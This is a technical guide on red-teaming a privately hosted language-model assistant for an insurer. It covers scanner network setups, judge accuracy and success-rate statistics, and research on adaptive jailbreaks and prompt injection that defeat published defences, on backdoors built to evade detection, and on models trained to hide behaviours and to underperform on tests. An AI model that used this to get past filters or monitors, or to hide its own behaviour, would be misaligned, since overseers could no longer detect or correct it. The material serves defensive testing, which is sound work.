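Enkrypt's bridge sends a signal every 25 seconds so that firewalls and proxies don't close the connection as idle. If the connection drops anyway, the test run pauses while the bridge tries to reconnect. Enkrypt then repeats the failed calls, so no test case is lost. The run fails after about ten minutes without a bridge. To check the connection, administrators should query the bridge's status rather than use Enkrypt's ordinary health check, which tries to contact the model directly and therefore reports every relayed model as unhealthy.

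Palo Alto lets a customer connect several clients to one channel and sends requests to each in turn, so the scan can continue if one client fails. It treats the clients as interchangeable, so if the insurer put one on a subnet with no route to vLLM, that client's share of the prompts would presumably fail.

Both suppliers make it easy to leave a relay running all the time. Enkrypt recommends an always-on machine for regular scans, and Palo Alto promotes its persistent connection for continuous monitoring. The insurer loses little by running the relay only during scans, which prevents a thief from using it at other times.

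### A public address for the model

Check Point's AI Red Teaming, formerly Lakera Red, works the other way round. Its servers open a connection to the model, so the model needs an address that works from the public internet. Lakera's *Networking* rules out both a private link into the customer's cloud network and a scanner that runs there. It suggests three ways to expose a private model:

- **A public hostname.** The insurer adds a public name to the gateway that already handles its incoming web traffic and connects that name only to the system under test.
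- **A mirrored copy.** The insurer runs a second vLLM server in a separate network or cloud account, with its own public address.
- **A reverse proxy.** The insurer places a small server in a zone between the internet and the internal network. The server accepts Check Point's requests and forwards them to the private endpoint.

With a reverse proxy, the Novak prompt can travel like this:

1. Check Point's server connects to the proxy's public name and sends the prompt with a key that the insurer created for the test.
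2. The proxy checks that key, replaces it with vLLM's own key and forwards the prompt to 10.20.0.15. A new firewall rule allows the proxy, and no other machine in that zone, to do so.
3. vLLM returns the letter to the proxy.
4. The proxy returns the letter to Check Point.

Check Point never receives vLLM's key in this arrangement, but it would need that key if the insurer instead published a hostname that led straight to the vLLM server.

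Testing a mirrored copy keeps outsiders off the working server, but the results apply to that server only if the copy has the same weights, compression and chat template. The copy can also expose private data. If the model memorised Mrs Novak's letter during fine-tuning, the letter is also in the copied weights, which are now on a machine that can be reached from the internet.

#### Why an address list is not a login

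The insurer could set its firewall to accept connections only from the IP addresses that Check Point's service uses. Lakera publishes these addresses but warns that allowing them "is not authentication". Check Point runs the service on Convex, a cloud platform whose customers in each region all share the same addresses.

An attacker could therefore open a Convex account in the right region and write a short program that calls the insurer's public hostname. The request would come from an address on the list, so the firewall would let it through. If vLLM did not require an API key, the attacker could query the model as freely as Check Point does.

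Addresses that belong to a single supplier would not solve the problem either. Palo Alto Networks' *REST API or Streaming or WebSocket Connection Method* describes an address list, with fixed addresses for each region, as an alternative to the company's relay. Unless the supplier checks who owns a target, another customer could enter the insurer's hostname and attack it from an approved address.

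An IP address shows only which network a request came from, so the endpoint needs a key or token to identify the sender. Lakera recommends one for any publicly reachable wrapper, a program that translates between its scanner and the customer's system. A list of allowed IP addresses is still useful as a second barrier because it blocks automated programs that search the internet for open servers.

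A forgotten test address could leave the insurer's model exposed, as the Ollama servers were. Keeping the hostname secret would not help much, because certificate authorities record the names on public certificates in logs that anyone can search. Before the scan begins, the insurer should set a date for removing the hostname and the firewall rule.

Check Point also offers a preview feature that avoids the public address. Lakera's *Quickstart* describes a software kit that lets the customer's program fetch attack prompts over an outgoing connection. That program then calls the model, so vLLM's key can stay inside the private network. The answers presumably still go to Check Point for grading.

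### What "air-gapped" means

Palo Alto Networks' *Secure AI Red Teaming with Network Channels* recommends the relay for customers with "air-gapped systems", but also describes it as a program that keeps a permanent outgoing connection to the company. A strictly air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks, so it could not use the relay.

*Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes a strict definition from a US government glossary, which requires that the two systems have no physical connection and that data pass between them only by hand. The message is from a discussion among people who set security rules for certificate authorities, and one participant suggested ruling out wireless connections as well. A relay violates both of the glossary's conditions because it needs a network connection and moves data automatically.

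Many companies use the term "air-gapped" more loosely. IBM's *What is an air gap?* includes "logical" and "cloud" air gaps alongside physical ones. GitLab's *Offline environments* gives "air-gapped" as another name for networks that firewall rules merely restrict. Palo Alto probably means this kind of network, where a relay works because a few approved outgoing connections are allowed, even though incoming ones are impossible.

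The insurer can check whether the model's network is air-gapped by asking whether any machine on it can open a connection to the outside. If so, the network is restricted but not strictly air-gapped. Otherwise, the relay will fail. Adding a firewall exception or a cable to make it work would remove the air gap for every system on the network, so administrators should not do this as a step in installing a scanner.

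#### Updates and results on a disconnected network

Tenable's *Considerations for Air-Gapped Environments* sets out a procedure for the company's conventional vulnerability scanners. The customer installs both the scanners and the console that controls them in every isolated network. Someone then downloads the updates on an internet-connected computer and calculates each file's checksum, a short code that changes if the file does. If the checksum matches the one Tenable publishes, that person carries the files to the isolated network and loads them.

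Tenable recommends updating the checks at least once a month and the console at least once a year, preferably every quarter. A few checks cannot run without internet access, such as one that looks up whether a machine belongs to a botnet, a group of hijacked computers. Garak's check for invented software packages can run offline, but only after someone has downloaded its list of PyPI package names and moved it into the private network.

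Qualys' *Start Offline Scanning* describes an offline scanner, a virtual machine that moves between networks and has two modes. In "cloud sync" mode, the scanner connects to Qualys, downloads new checks and uploads finished results. In "offline scanning" mode, it connects to the isolated network and has no contact with Qualys. An administrator switches modes and, if necessary, changes the network cable or adapter.

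Qualys' *Upload Scan Results* warns against restarting the scanner between the scan and the upload, because a restart deletes some of the data. The administrator has to suspend the virtual machine instead and resume it on the other network. This is inconvenient, but the security risk is greater. The same machine connects to the internet and the isolated network in turn, so it could carry malicious software into the isolated network or confidential data out of it. If its host computer were ever connected to both at once, the network would no longer be isolated.

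Qualys describes the offline scanner as a tool for scanning Windows and Linux machines and network devices for vulnerabilities, so it may not be able to run TotalAI's attacks on a model.

Results from a model scan need closer review before they leave the network than a list of outdated software does, because they may quote confidential text, such as the Novak letter, word for word. Before anyone copies the report to a portable drive, an employee with permission to see the data should read it and remove those passages, or export only the counts of findings. On networks where data may enter but never leave, the owner has to read the report inside the network.

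### The three routes compared

| | Scanner inside | Relay | Public address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Qualys, Trend Micro | Palo Alto Networks, Enkrypt AI | Check Point (Lakera) |
| Connection through the firewall | Outgoing, for jobs, grading or results | Outgoing, open throughout the scan | Incoming |
| Who holds the model's key | Qualys; with Trend Micro, the customer | The supplier, unless a local adapter or proxy adds the key | The supplier, unless a reverse proxy substitutes its own key |
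| What leaves the network | Findings with Qualys; every answer with Trend Micro, unless the judge is local | Every answer | Every answer |
| New opening | A machine that can reach the private subnet | A machine inside that sends requests chosen outside | An address that anyone on the internet can try |
| Most important precaution | Check where the judge runs and what the findings quote | Restrict which machines the relay can reach | Require a key, and remove the address after the scan |
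| Use across a strict air gap | Only with tools that run offline and people who carry the files | Impossible | Impossible |

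## Generating attacks and grading answers without outside services

A test run inside the insurer's network can still send Mrs Novak's letter to an outside judge, as can happen with Trend Micro's scanner. Many scanners also use an attacker model, a second AI model that writes or refines the prompts. Suppliers often run both the judge and the attacker model on their own servers.

### What promptfoo sends out

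Promptfoo has unusually detailed documentation on this point. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* divides a red-team test into three operations:

- Test generation writes the attack prompts.
- Target evaluation sends them to the model and collects the answers.
- Result grading decides which answers count as failures.

Suppose the insurer installs promptfoo on a machine beside the vLLM server and keeps the default settings. Target evaluation always runs locally, so the prompts travel to 10.20.0.15 and the answers come back without leaving the subnet. To write the prompts and grade the answers, promptfoo uses a hosted service unless it finds an OpenAI key or a usable ChatGPT login on the machine. The service receives the insurer's description of the assistant, the settings of the chosen tests and the user's email address to write the prompts. For grading, it receives each prompt, each answer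 and the grading criteria, so the Novak letter leaves the network at this step.

The model's weights and any keys stored in environment variables stay where they are. But if an administrator pastes a key into the form for setting up a new target, the key can go to the service with the rest of the form. The command `promptfoo redteam poison`, which prepares documents containing hidden attack instructions, uploads each document in full, even if the user has supplied an OpenAI key.

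For most other tests, supplying that key sends generation and grading through the insurer's own OpenAI account. Because OpenAI bought Promptfoo, this may change which contract covers the letter more than who receives it. To keep the letter in-house, the insurer has to configure a local model for grading and a second setting for generation. Promptfoo warns that `redteam.provider` controls how it grades results, not how it generates probes. An administrator who sets only that field keeps the answers private but may still send out the description of the assistant.

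#### Tests that need the hosted service

Some of Promptfoo's tests need its hosted service and do not work with a local model at all. These include every test for harmful content and bias, and special sets for medicine, finance and insurance. They also include tests the insurer would miss more, which check for indirect prompt injection or try to read another person's records, use functions reserved for other users, or make a server fetch an internal address. Several strategies that adapt a prompt to the target's replies also need the hosted service.

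A local run therefore omits some of the checks that a private assistant with document search and tools needs most. The insurer can do some of these checks by hand, testing the search index and the tools directly as the OWASP AI Exchange recommends.

It could also split the job between two machines. A connected computer would generate prompts from a neutral description, such as "a help desk for office staff", and someone would carry the file into the private network, where a local judge would grade the answers. Because no answer would leave the network, an attacker model outside it would receive no replies, and the test would be limited to attacks that promptfoo can write in advance.

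#### Why the off switch is not a firewall

Setting `PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_REMOTE_GENERATION` to true stops promptfoo from falling back on its hosted service to generate red-team tests. Promptfoo describes the setting as "not a network isolation guarantee", because the program also contacts outside services for usage reports, licence checks, sharing and cloud synchronisation, which have separate controls. If the user has configured an outside model as the judge, promptfoo still sends answers to it.

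Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions* lists five settings for offline use but notes that they are not a network firewall. One setting turns off usage reports, but promptfoo records that choice by sending a one-time message that may include the user's email address or ID.

If no data may leave the network, the insurer should block the machine's outgoing connections before running promptfoo for the first time. Any function that depends on an outside service will then fail visibly. Promptfoo also sells an on-premises edition, which the company says runs every test without sending data to external servers.

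### Fixed prompts and local attacker models

The simplest substitute for a hosted attacker model is a fixed list of prompts, which most of garak's probes use. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a Red Hat tutorial, uses the example of a team that has released an internal chatbot built on an open-weight model and is asked by security colleagues whether anyone has tried to jailbreak it. Aracan runs a single prompt-injection probe on hardware the team already owns. This is a sensible first test, though one probe covers one kind of weakness.

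Qualys made a similar choice for its scanner. It used only jailbreaks that need no attacker model, to keep the product "lightweight and easier to deploy" and so that customers wouldn't need extra resources. The prototype had more than 20 jailbreak methods and about 1,000 questions, which Qualys later cut to around 600. It still used an AI model to judge the answers, so the insurer has to ask where that model runs.

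Testing with a fixed list of prompts doesn't allow for follow-up. If the assistant refuses to complete the Novak letter but mentions that it can discuss "sample correspondence", a person would pursue the hint, but a fixed-list test continues with the next prompt. If the list is public, the model's developer may have trained the model to refuse the prompts on it. General lists also lack details specific to the insurer, such as the name of its personnel folder.

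A local attacker model can pursue the hint if it is capable enough. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) compared attackers and targets by their scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test. Stronger models were better attackers and harder targets, and attacks became much less effective once the target was more capable than the attacker. The insurer probably gives its best hardware to the assistant and would have to run the attacker on whatever remains. If a small attacker fails against the larger assistant, an outsider using a leading commercial model might still succeed. The insurer could borrow the larger server for a weekend to run a stronger attacker, or at least use a copy of the assistant's own model as the attacker.

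An AI agent can also choose the attacks. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, tested such an agent, made by their company Dreadnode, on Meta's Llama Scout. An operator described the aims in ordinary language, and nobody wrote any code. In about three hours, the agent ran 674 attacks for 68 goals, using 7,727 trials.

The headline attack success rate of 85% is too high. It corresponds to 573 "findings" from 674 attacks, but the same results list only 401 full jailbreaks (59.5% of attacks) and 20 partial ones. The other 253 attacks ended in refusals. At least 152 of the findings must therefore be refusals, which is also the number of findings the agent rated as low severity.

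Dheekonda and colleagues did not have experts do the same job for comparison, so the three hours do not show how much time the agent saves or what it misses. The test also wasn't private, because the model they used, Kimi K2, ran on an outside company's servers. Kimi K2 was both the attacker and the judge, so any blind spot it had would have affected both jobs. An organisation could run Kimi K2 internally because its weights are public, but it has about a trillion of them, compared with 8 billion in the insurer's model.

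### How often judges are wrong

A judge inside the network can be a string rule (a search for particular words), a trained classifier, or an ordinary chat model with written grading instructions. Garak uses the first two.

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) was the first hands-on comparison of the scanners garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval. Garak and CyberSecEval, which relied on fixed prompts and string or pattern rules, reported the more effective attacks. But each scanner graded its own attacks, and when the researchers labelled more than 1,000 answers by hand, they found errors of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks. One garak rule missed a jailbreak because the answer lacked a colon. The model judges in PyRIT and Giskard were more reliable. These results are dated, since garak has gone from version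 0.9 to 0.18, but the grading problem remains.

*Agentic Security* (2026) describes a run in which most of the many jailbreaks reported by a testing tool were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It roughly estimates that the string rules most tools use by default catch about 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flag about 30% of harmless answers.

String rules work much better when the insurer knows exactly what to look for. Before fine-tuning, it can add a fictitious customer with an invented policy number to the letters. This planted item is called a canary, and an answer that contains the number is almost certainly a leak. The rule would still miss the number if the model spelled it out in words.

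For the other two kinds of judge, the most useful figures come from *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026). Gao tested four open models on a single modest graphics processor, a set-up that almost any organisation could copy, and compared their verdicts on 596 answers with the majority vote of three people. The people considered 270 of the answers (45%) harmful. The counts in this table are calculated from Gao's published rates.

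| Judge | Harmful answers caught, of 270 | Harmless answers flagged, of 326 | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 41 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 3 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 2 | 3% |

An organisation that picked the smallest chat model as its judge would have concluded that attacks rarely worked. Gao did not tune the grading instructions, and these chat models date from 2024, so a newer model with better instructions may grade well. The insurer can find out only by checking the model it intends to use.

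The classifier's score depends on how common successful attacks are, which makes it a less safe choice than it appears. It flagged 16% of the harmless answers. In a test where only 5% of attacks succeed, the same error rates would produce a reported success rate of 20%, and three out of four flagged answers would be harmless.

Judges also do worse on the answers that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four open-weight judges, including the HarmBench classifier, against more than 6,400 human labels. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, they did little better than chance. The researchers labelled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result therefore applies to doubtful cases, not to a whole scan. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because they were sometimes unanimously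 wrong.

The same study found that some attacks benefit from these mistakes. An attack that tries thousands of variations and stops at the first flagged answer gives the judge thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. A scanner with a local attacker model can have the same problem. The remedy is to continue past the first flagged answer, collect several for each goal, and have someone read them.

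### Correcting the attack success rate

Suppose the insurer's scanner makes 2,000 attempts and 100 of them truly succeed, a rate of 5%. The judge catches 90% of the successes, or 90 hits, and wrongly flags 5% of the 1,900 failures, which adds 95 false hits. The scanner therefore reports 185 hits, or 9.25%. This is nearly double the true rate, even though the judge graded almost 95% of the answers correctly, because there were 19 failures for every success. With the default string rules that *Agentic Security* describes, the scanner would report 33%.

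If the insurer knows how often the judge errs, it can work backwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$p = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Here

- *p* is the estimated true attack success rate,
- *q* is the rate that the judge reports,
- *s* is the judge's sensitivity, the share of successful attacks that it flags, and
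- *c* is its specificity, the share of failed attacks that it correctly leaves alone.

Hits include true successes, which contribute *sp*, and false alarms, which contribute (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*). Their sum is *q*, and solving for *p* gives the formula. In the example, *q* is 0.0925, *s* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.95, so the numerator is 0.0425 and the denominator is 0.85. Dividing them gives 0.05, the true 5%.

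With these error rates, the judge's measured rate is too high when the true rate is below one in three and too low when it is above. A well-defended model will usually have a low true rate, so the judge will produce more false alarms than misses.

To estimate *s* and *c*, employees with permission to see the data have to label a sample of answers by hand. The sample must include answers that the judge did not flag, to show which successful attacks it misses. Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that accounts for the sample's size. If the insurer's staff label 100 successes and 100 failures, and the judge is right about 90 of the successes and 95 of the failures, the interval around the corrected 5% runs from zero to about 9%. Labelling 1,000 failures instead of 100 narrows it to roughly 3% to 7%. Extra failures help more than extra successes here because the judge makes most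 of its mistakes on failures. Failures are also easier to find.

The correction cannot make up for a bad judge. When *s* and *c* add up to barely more than 1, the denominator is close to zero and the result becomes unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. If the sum is 1.1, an error of one percentage point in *q* shifts the estimate by ten points.

The insurer should also label a fresh sample and remeasure *s* and *c* whenever it changes the attack or the model under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the same judge's accuracy varied with each.

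### When no attack succeeds

Even if every attempt fails, the true success rate may be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, the upper 95% confidence bound on the true rate. After 2,000 failed attempts, the insurer can rule out rates above about 0.15% with 95% confidence.

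Small tests can easily miss rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model which fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 73% chance of getting a perfect score on a set of 313 prompts. It takes about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%.

The bound of 3/*n* assumes that the judge misses nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that carry out transactions, reports a batch in which the judge found no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction formula cannot correct for this, because it gives zero or less when *q* is zero. If the insurer used the weakest judge in Gao's test, which caught 6% of harmful answers, zero hits in 2,000 attempts would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.5%.

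The bound also depends on what counts as an attempt. Five answers to each of 400 prompts make 2,000 answers, but if the model tends to handle a repeated prompt the same way, the evidence is closer to 400 attempts and the bound closer to 0.75%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that even AI developers' reports of zero or near-zero rates are based on different counts. One used the number of repeated runs of a single task, while another used the number of tasks, each tried 30 times. A "0%" in a supplier's brochure means little unless the supplier says what it counted and how it chose the attempts.

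An attacker who can keep trying can still succeed even if each attempt has only a 0.15% chance of working. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives the chance of at least one success in *N* independent attempts as 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. At 0.15% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 78%.

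The bound applies only to attempts chosen in the same way as those in the test, so it does not cover an attacker who reads each refusal and rewrites the next prompt accordingly. If some wording makes the assistant print the Novak letter every time, but the scanner's list does not contain that wording, the scanner will report zero leaks whether it makes 2,000 attempts or 2 million.

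## What testers can see: outputs only, some internals, or everything

A scanner sees only the assistant's answers, so if its list lacks the right wording, it has no other information to work from. The insurer could also let its testers read the system prompt and the document search logs, examine the file of weights, or monitor the numbers inside the model as it writes.

Once testers can reach a model, how much they can learn from it depends on their depth of access, whether they are inside or outside the network. Their network position only affects which machines they can reach. The Qualys appliance on the insurer's subnet sends chat requests and reads the replies, so it gets no more information about the model than a stranger could if the endpoint were public.

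Testers classify their access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, they see only inputs and outputs. With grey-box access, they also see some of the internals, and with white-box access they see all of them, including the weights.

### Two hard cases

Suppose the insurer sends an outside auditor a copy of the fine-tuned weights on an encrypted drive. The auditor has white-box access to the model and can train it further or search its weights for hidden triggers. But without access to the insurer's network, the auditor cannot tell whether the vLLM server requires a key or whether the document search returns personnel files. The model is only one layer of the assistant, so "white-box" is ambiguous unless the tester names the layer.

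In the other case, an outsider cannot reach the insurer's model but knows which open-weight model it was built on, and can download and study that base model. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) calls this "no-box" access, because the attacker never gets a reply from the target. The researchers fine-tuned each of eight open-weight chat models on five public data sets. They then wrote jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests, using only the base model and fine-tuned versions other than the target. Depending on the base model, between 63% and 89% of these jailbreaks worked on the target. Methods that did not use the base model had success rates below 26% in all but one of 32 comparisons.

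The figures are for jailbreaks sent as prompts to small models from 2023 and 2024. An outsider would more likely have to hide the jailbreak in a document, which may work less often. Still, if a private model's parent is public, attackers can use the parent to find weaknesses in the private model.

### Two taxonomies that use the same words

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, wrote for AI developers who let outsiders test a model before release. They treat access to the model, information about it and time as three separate things, then combine them into three levels:

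- **AL1** gives black-box access and minimal information.
- **AL2** gives grey-box access and substantial information.
- **AL3** gives white-box access and comprehensive information.

AL1 and AL2 allow at least 20 business days, and AL3 allows more. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), written for investigators who reconstruct what an AI system did after an incident, uses "grey box" in a different sense.

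| What the tester gets | Charnock and colleagues | Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Black-box | Black-box |
| The system prompt | Information, from AL1 | Grey-box |
| Tools and document search | Configuration, as information from AL2 | Grey-box, including the logs |
| Activity inside the model | Partly grey-box, fully white-box | White-box |
| Training data | Information, in detail at AL3 | White-box |

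Under Dehghantanha and Homayoun's definition, a tester who has the system prompt and the tool logs but cannot see inside the model is therefore a grey-box tester. Charnock and colleagues would call the same person a black-box tester and treat the prompt and logs as documentation. Sources also disagree about access to the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box access, while Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, count it as black-box.

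Dehghantanha and Homayoun define access by what investigators can obtain, whatever their job. In their example, a financial firm's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. When investigating the incident, the firm can compare its logs, prompts and document store but cannot inspect the supplier's model. The supplier can check whether somebody poisoned the training data. A regulator who sees only the harmful answers has to experiment from outside and will reach a less certain conclusion.

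The insurer doesn't fit neatly into either scheme because it has the weights and its own 20,000 letters, but not the data the supplier used to train the base model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun accept that access is often fragmented in this way. A test report is more useful if it lists what the testers saw than if it gives a colour label such as "grey box".

The levels matter most to AI developers. Charnock and colleagues interpret them as matching three standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods), though they say the code allows other interpretations. In January 2026 they found that no outside evaluator had yet tested a closed model with white-box access. Two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week with it. Lack of time also reduces the value of the other two kinds of access,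 since evaluators with only a few days cannot make much use of extensive documentation.

### What each kind of access adds

Testers who see only outputs can count how often an attack succeeds and rewrite prompts based on the replies. They can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the input switches on. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write 512 texts freely, and only one was related to the backdoor, though it would not have triggered it.

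Token probabilities are more informative. A token is a word or part of a word, and a language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one. Suppose the insurer's canary, the fictitious customer it planted among the letters, has an eight-digit policy number, and the model, given the customer's name, assigns a probability of 50% to each correct digit. The model will write the full number in about 0.4% of its answers (0.5 to the eighth power), so a tester who asks 100 times has a two-in-three chance of never seeing it. If the inference server returns probabilities, the tester can submit the name and number once and calculate the 0.4% from the probabilities of the digits. A random guess would have a one in 100 million chance of being right, so the model has memorised the number.

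With access to system prompts, document stores and tool logs, testers can see what the application did before it answered, including any personnel file it retrieved but left out of the answer. Documentation also helps testers target their attacks. Nasr and colleagues attacked a defence called MELON, which runs a model twice and compares the tools it tries to use. Their automated search got past MELON in 76% of cases with no information about how the defence worked, and in 95% when they assumed the attacker had read the published paper and code.

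Testers can also switch filters off one at a time. Suppose 5 of 1,000 attack prompts succeed against the complete assistant, 80 succeed with the answer filter off, and 300 succeed with the prompt filter off too. Most of the protection then comes from the filters, and anyone who can send these prompts straight to the vLLM server would succeed with 30% of them. Charnock and colleagues class this kind of testing as black-box access because the tester still sees only answers, but it requires the owner's cooperation.

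Testers need a model's weights to compute gradients. A gradient shows how small changes to the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen answer, so a program can improve a prompt step by step instead of guessing. This process is slow. According to Nasr and colleagues, one well-known method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to produce a single 20-token addition. They call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Against one defence, their gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time, and an attacker model that learned from the target's replies succeeded 98% of the time.

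Testers can use fine-tuning to check whether a model has lost a behaviour or merely stopped showing it. They train a copy on a few examples and see whether the behaviour returns. *TamperBench* (2026) collects such attacks in one toolkit and measures both the model's harmfulness and its general ability afterwards. Without the ability measurement, a model that has become useless could be mistaken for a safe one.

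### Whether deeper access finds more

Tan and colleagues ran two older attack methods with and without the target's weights, which nearly isolates the effect of access. Across the eight base models, the first method succeeded on an average of 50% of requests with the fine-tuned target's weights and 22% with only the base model's. For the second method, the averages were 60% and 37%. But their new method averaged 76% without any access to the target, so a better method can make up for poorer access.

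Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight "unlearning" methods to Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model. These methods were meant to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone cause harm. This gave them 65 versions, including one that other researchers had released. They attacked each version in five ways that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the weights or the model's internal activity.

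The most successful unlearning method cut the model's score on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge from 70% to 26%, where guessing would give about 25%. The best prompt attack raised the score to only 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. A tester who had tried only prompt attacks would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions, and a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. No fine-tuning run used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, which suggests that the training mostly uncovered knowledge the models already had. One unlearning method resisted, with a score of 36% after the worst attack, but its models could barely hold a conversation. All 65 versions descend from one small model, so the proportions may differ for other models.

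Inspecting the weights can also reveal backdoors, at least those not designed to evade inspection. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that reads the weights file without running the model. On two very small models, it identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. It identified none of the 16 backdoors designed to evade it. A Microsoft scanner also runs the model and examines its internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones, but may miss triggers that depend on context.

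#### When more access did not help

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found much less benefit. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. The agent ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

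With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools, which read or alter the model's internal activity, raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made the agent perform slightly worse on the models most strongly trained not to confess. One tool, which pushes the model towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3% because the model began to confess to faults it did not have and the agent pursued them.

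Sheshadri and colleagues give several reasons. The agent often ignored a useful tool, got lost in noisy output, or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. On some models biased against AI regulation, ordinary chat uncovered the bias in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that lists the concepts active inside the model raised that to 8, but two of the black-box tools each reached 15.

These results conflict less with Che and colleagues' than they seem to. Che and colleagues tested whether the model still had something they already knew to look for. The agent in AuditBench had to name a behaviour that nobody had described to it, which is harder to do by examining a model's internals. That agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might make better use of the same tools.

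The best "black-box" tools in AuditBench also need more control than a chat window gives. One has the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format, another has it write the user's next message, and a third supplies the first words of its answer. Public chatbots usually don't allow any of these, but an organisation that runs its own inference server can allow them all. The insurer can provide this access at almost no cost, so these tools are worth trying before ones that read the model's internals.

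Some problems may still need those tools. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

How testers use a model's replies can matter as much as how much of the model they can see. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adjusting their methods to each one and using a large amount of computing power. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

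Two of these defences rely on prompting. One marks the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the search. The search also beat three of four separate filters more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time.

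People did better than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively succeeded in every one of a selected group of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. This compares many people with one program, so it does not show that a single hired tester would beat the program. The success rates for different defences are also not comparable, because the test was different for each defence.

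An automated attacker has since outperformed human contestants on one such challenge. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model trained to attack other models with prompt injections. The model writes an attack, tries it on the target and uses the result to revise the attack. It often receives token probabilities too, which gives it somewhat more than black-box access. In an earlier experiment with another attacker model, Wallace and colleagues found that revising one attack worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

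GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time, which is encouraging, but OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train that model. On sets of strong attacks and unfamiliar scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of the training, GPT-5.6's resistance rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

The insurer can keep a fixed list of attacks to check that an update has not reintroduced an old vulnerability. To find new vulnerabilities, it needs an attacker who gets feedback. Its own testers have an advantage over outsiders because they can give the attacker, whether a model or a person, each filter's verdict and each tool log entry after every attempt. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human red-teamers about every defence in the system for the same reason.

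### Flaws that no attacker could use

White-box tests sometimes turn up flaws that nobody could exploit. Some of Che and colleagues' attacks change numbers inside the model in ways that no typed prompt could, and fine-tuning requires a copy of the weights, so a claims handler at a keyboard can do neither. If reports count every such result as a critical vulnerability, the insurer's managers will soon stop reading them.

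Che and colleagues compare their method to designing a building for several times its expected load. A model that withstands tampering will probably withstand prompts that nobody has thought of yet. Their data partly support this. Adding tampering results to a statistical model improved its predictions of the worst prompt attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. But five of the 65 versions were exceptions when they used the UK institute's attack, so the safety margin is not guaranteed.

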